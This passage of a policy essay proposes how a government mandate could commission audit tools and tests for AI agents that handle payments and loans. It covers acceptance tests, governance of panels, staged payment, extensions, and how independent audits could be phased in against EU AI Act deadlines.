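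A mandate's acceptance test matters more than its deadline. If the mandate requires only "a standard on payment logs by October", the body that receives it can comply with a ten-page document that requires companies to keep "appropriate" logs. The test could use the same pass rule as the earlier example. A minister who can't judge a technical document can still understand that a checker found 71 of 100 omissions when it needed to find 95.

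Capture is most likely in writing the hidden logs and deciding disputed results. A vendor whose logger misses payments made through intermediaries might argue that such payments are too unusual to include. The agency should hear the argument, since vendors know which cases are realistic, but give the decision to a panel with a majority of auditors, banks, suppliers and others who bear the losses. The mandate should provide pay for panel members who have no employer to send them. Paying ten people $800 a day for 20 days each would cost $160,000, about a tenth of the budget for building the tool.

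Payment in stages gives the developer a reason to meet the interim dates. The developer might receive 30% for the draft format, 30% for a checker that runs, and 40% only after the checker passes the final test. M/613 also requires quarterly reports, but a report can describe a late project as "progressing well". Testing whether a program runs on 1 July shows whether the developer met that deadline.

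A mandate should allow for an extension, because a change in bank data formats could break the checker in September. The rule could allow one extension of up to three months, with published reasons, and only if the checker already finds at least 80 of the 100 omissions. Any further extension would need a new decision by the legislature. Meanwhile, auditors could use the latest version of the checker to look for missing payments, as long as nobody was penalized based on its results alone.

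Standards bodies might object that a government tool will split the market, with one log format in the US, another in the EU and a third in China. The risk is real, and a vendor that sells in all three would bear the cost. The fallback reduces this risk because any international format that passes the same tests replaces it, much as harmonised standards replace common specifications. Two governments could also share the planted faults even if they disagree about the pass mark.

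The mandate should have a separate clause on free access. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and M/613 refers to the judgment. If the format comes from ISO, the government may have to compensate ISO for lost sales.

### Working the calendar

Suppose work begins in January 2027 on an audit tool for an agent that decides on people's loan applications and pays out the money. The EU counts such an agent as high-risk, unlike the manufacturer's purchasing agent, so the duties for high-risk systems apply to it from 2 December 2027.

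| Route | Finished | Compared with December 2027 | Compared with August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's tool under the model mandate | October 2027 | 2 months early | 10 months early |
| Standard that takes 18 months | July 2028 | 7 months late | 1 month early |
| Standard that takes 36 months | January 2030 | 25 months late | 17 months late |
| Standard that uses ISO's new limit, with the full extension | April 2031 | 40 months late | 32 months late |

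The last row adds three months for the final vote and publication, which ISO's limit doesn't cover. An EU standard also needs the Commission's review. If that took another three months, even the 18-month project would miss the August 2028 date. A new international standard therefore can't be the first tool for either date. SC 42 should still start one, because the agency's tool will need an international successor. Meanwhile, the agency can build on the logging standard that is already a final draft.

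Nine months is short, but the task is small. If a legislator set the same deadline for tests of whether an agent treats borrowers honestly, the result would probably be a document instead of a test. People have to write realistic cases for those tests and agree on how to judge the answers, so a second mandate could allow 18 months and accept a limited first set.

M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the duties begin. If important standards are still missing then, the Commission will need another request. It could then name the test cases it wants in each area and commit to adopting common specifications by a fixed date if the standards don't arrive. Deciding by 1 July 2027, for example, would leave companies five months to prepare.

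The day the duties start is too early to make outside audits compulsory. The AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, and a government that wanted independent audits of these agents would need enough auditors. Suppose 400 lenders use such agents and one audit firm can examine 20 a year. Auditing every lender annually would take 20 qualified firms. If only five had qualified by June 2028, they could examine 100 lenders in the first year, and an order covering all 400 would produce long queues, higher fees and hasty reports.

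The mandate can extend the audit requirement to more lenders as the supply of auditors grows. The regulator would start with the 100 lenders whose agents can pay out the most, and add others as more audit firms passed the two-firm test of the auditor's guide. The mandate should also set a final date, such as December 2029, after which every lender needs an audit however many audit firms exist. Otherwise a shortage of auditors would become a reason for further delay, and the existing firms would have little reason to end the shortage because it lets them charge more. If there were still too few auditors by that date, the regulator could send its own inspectors, paid from a levy on the lenders.
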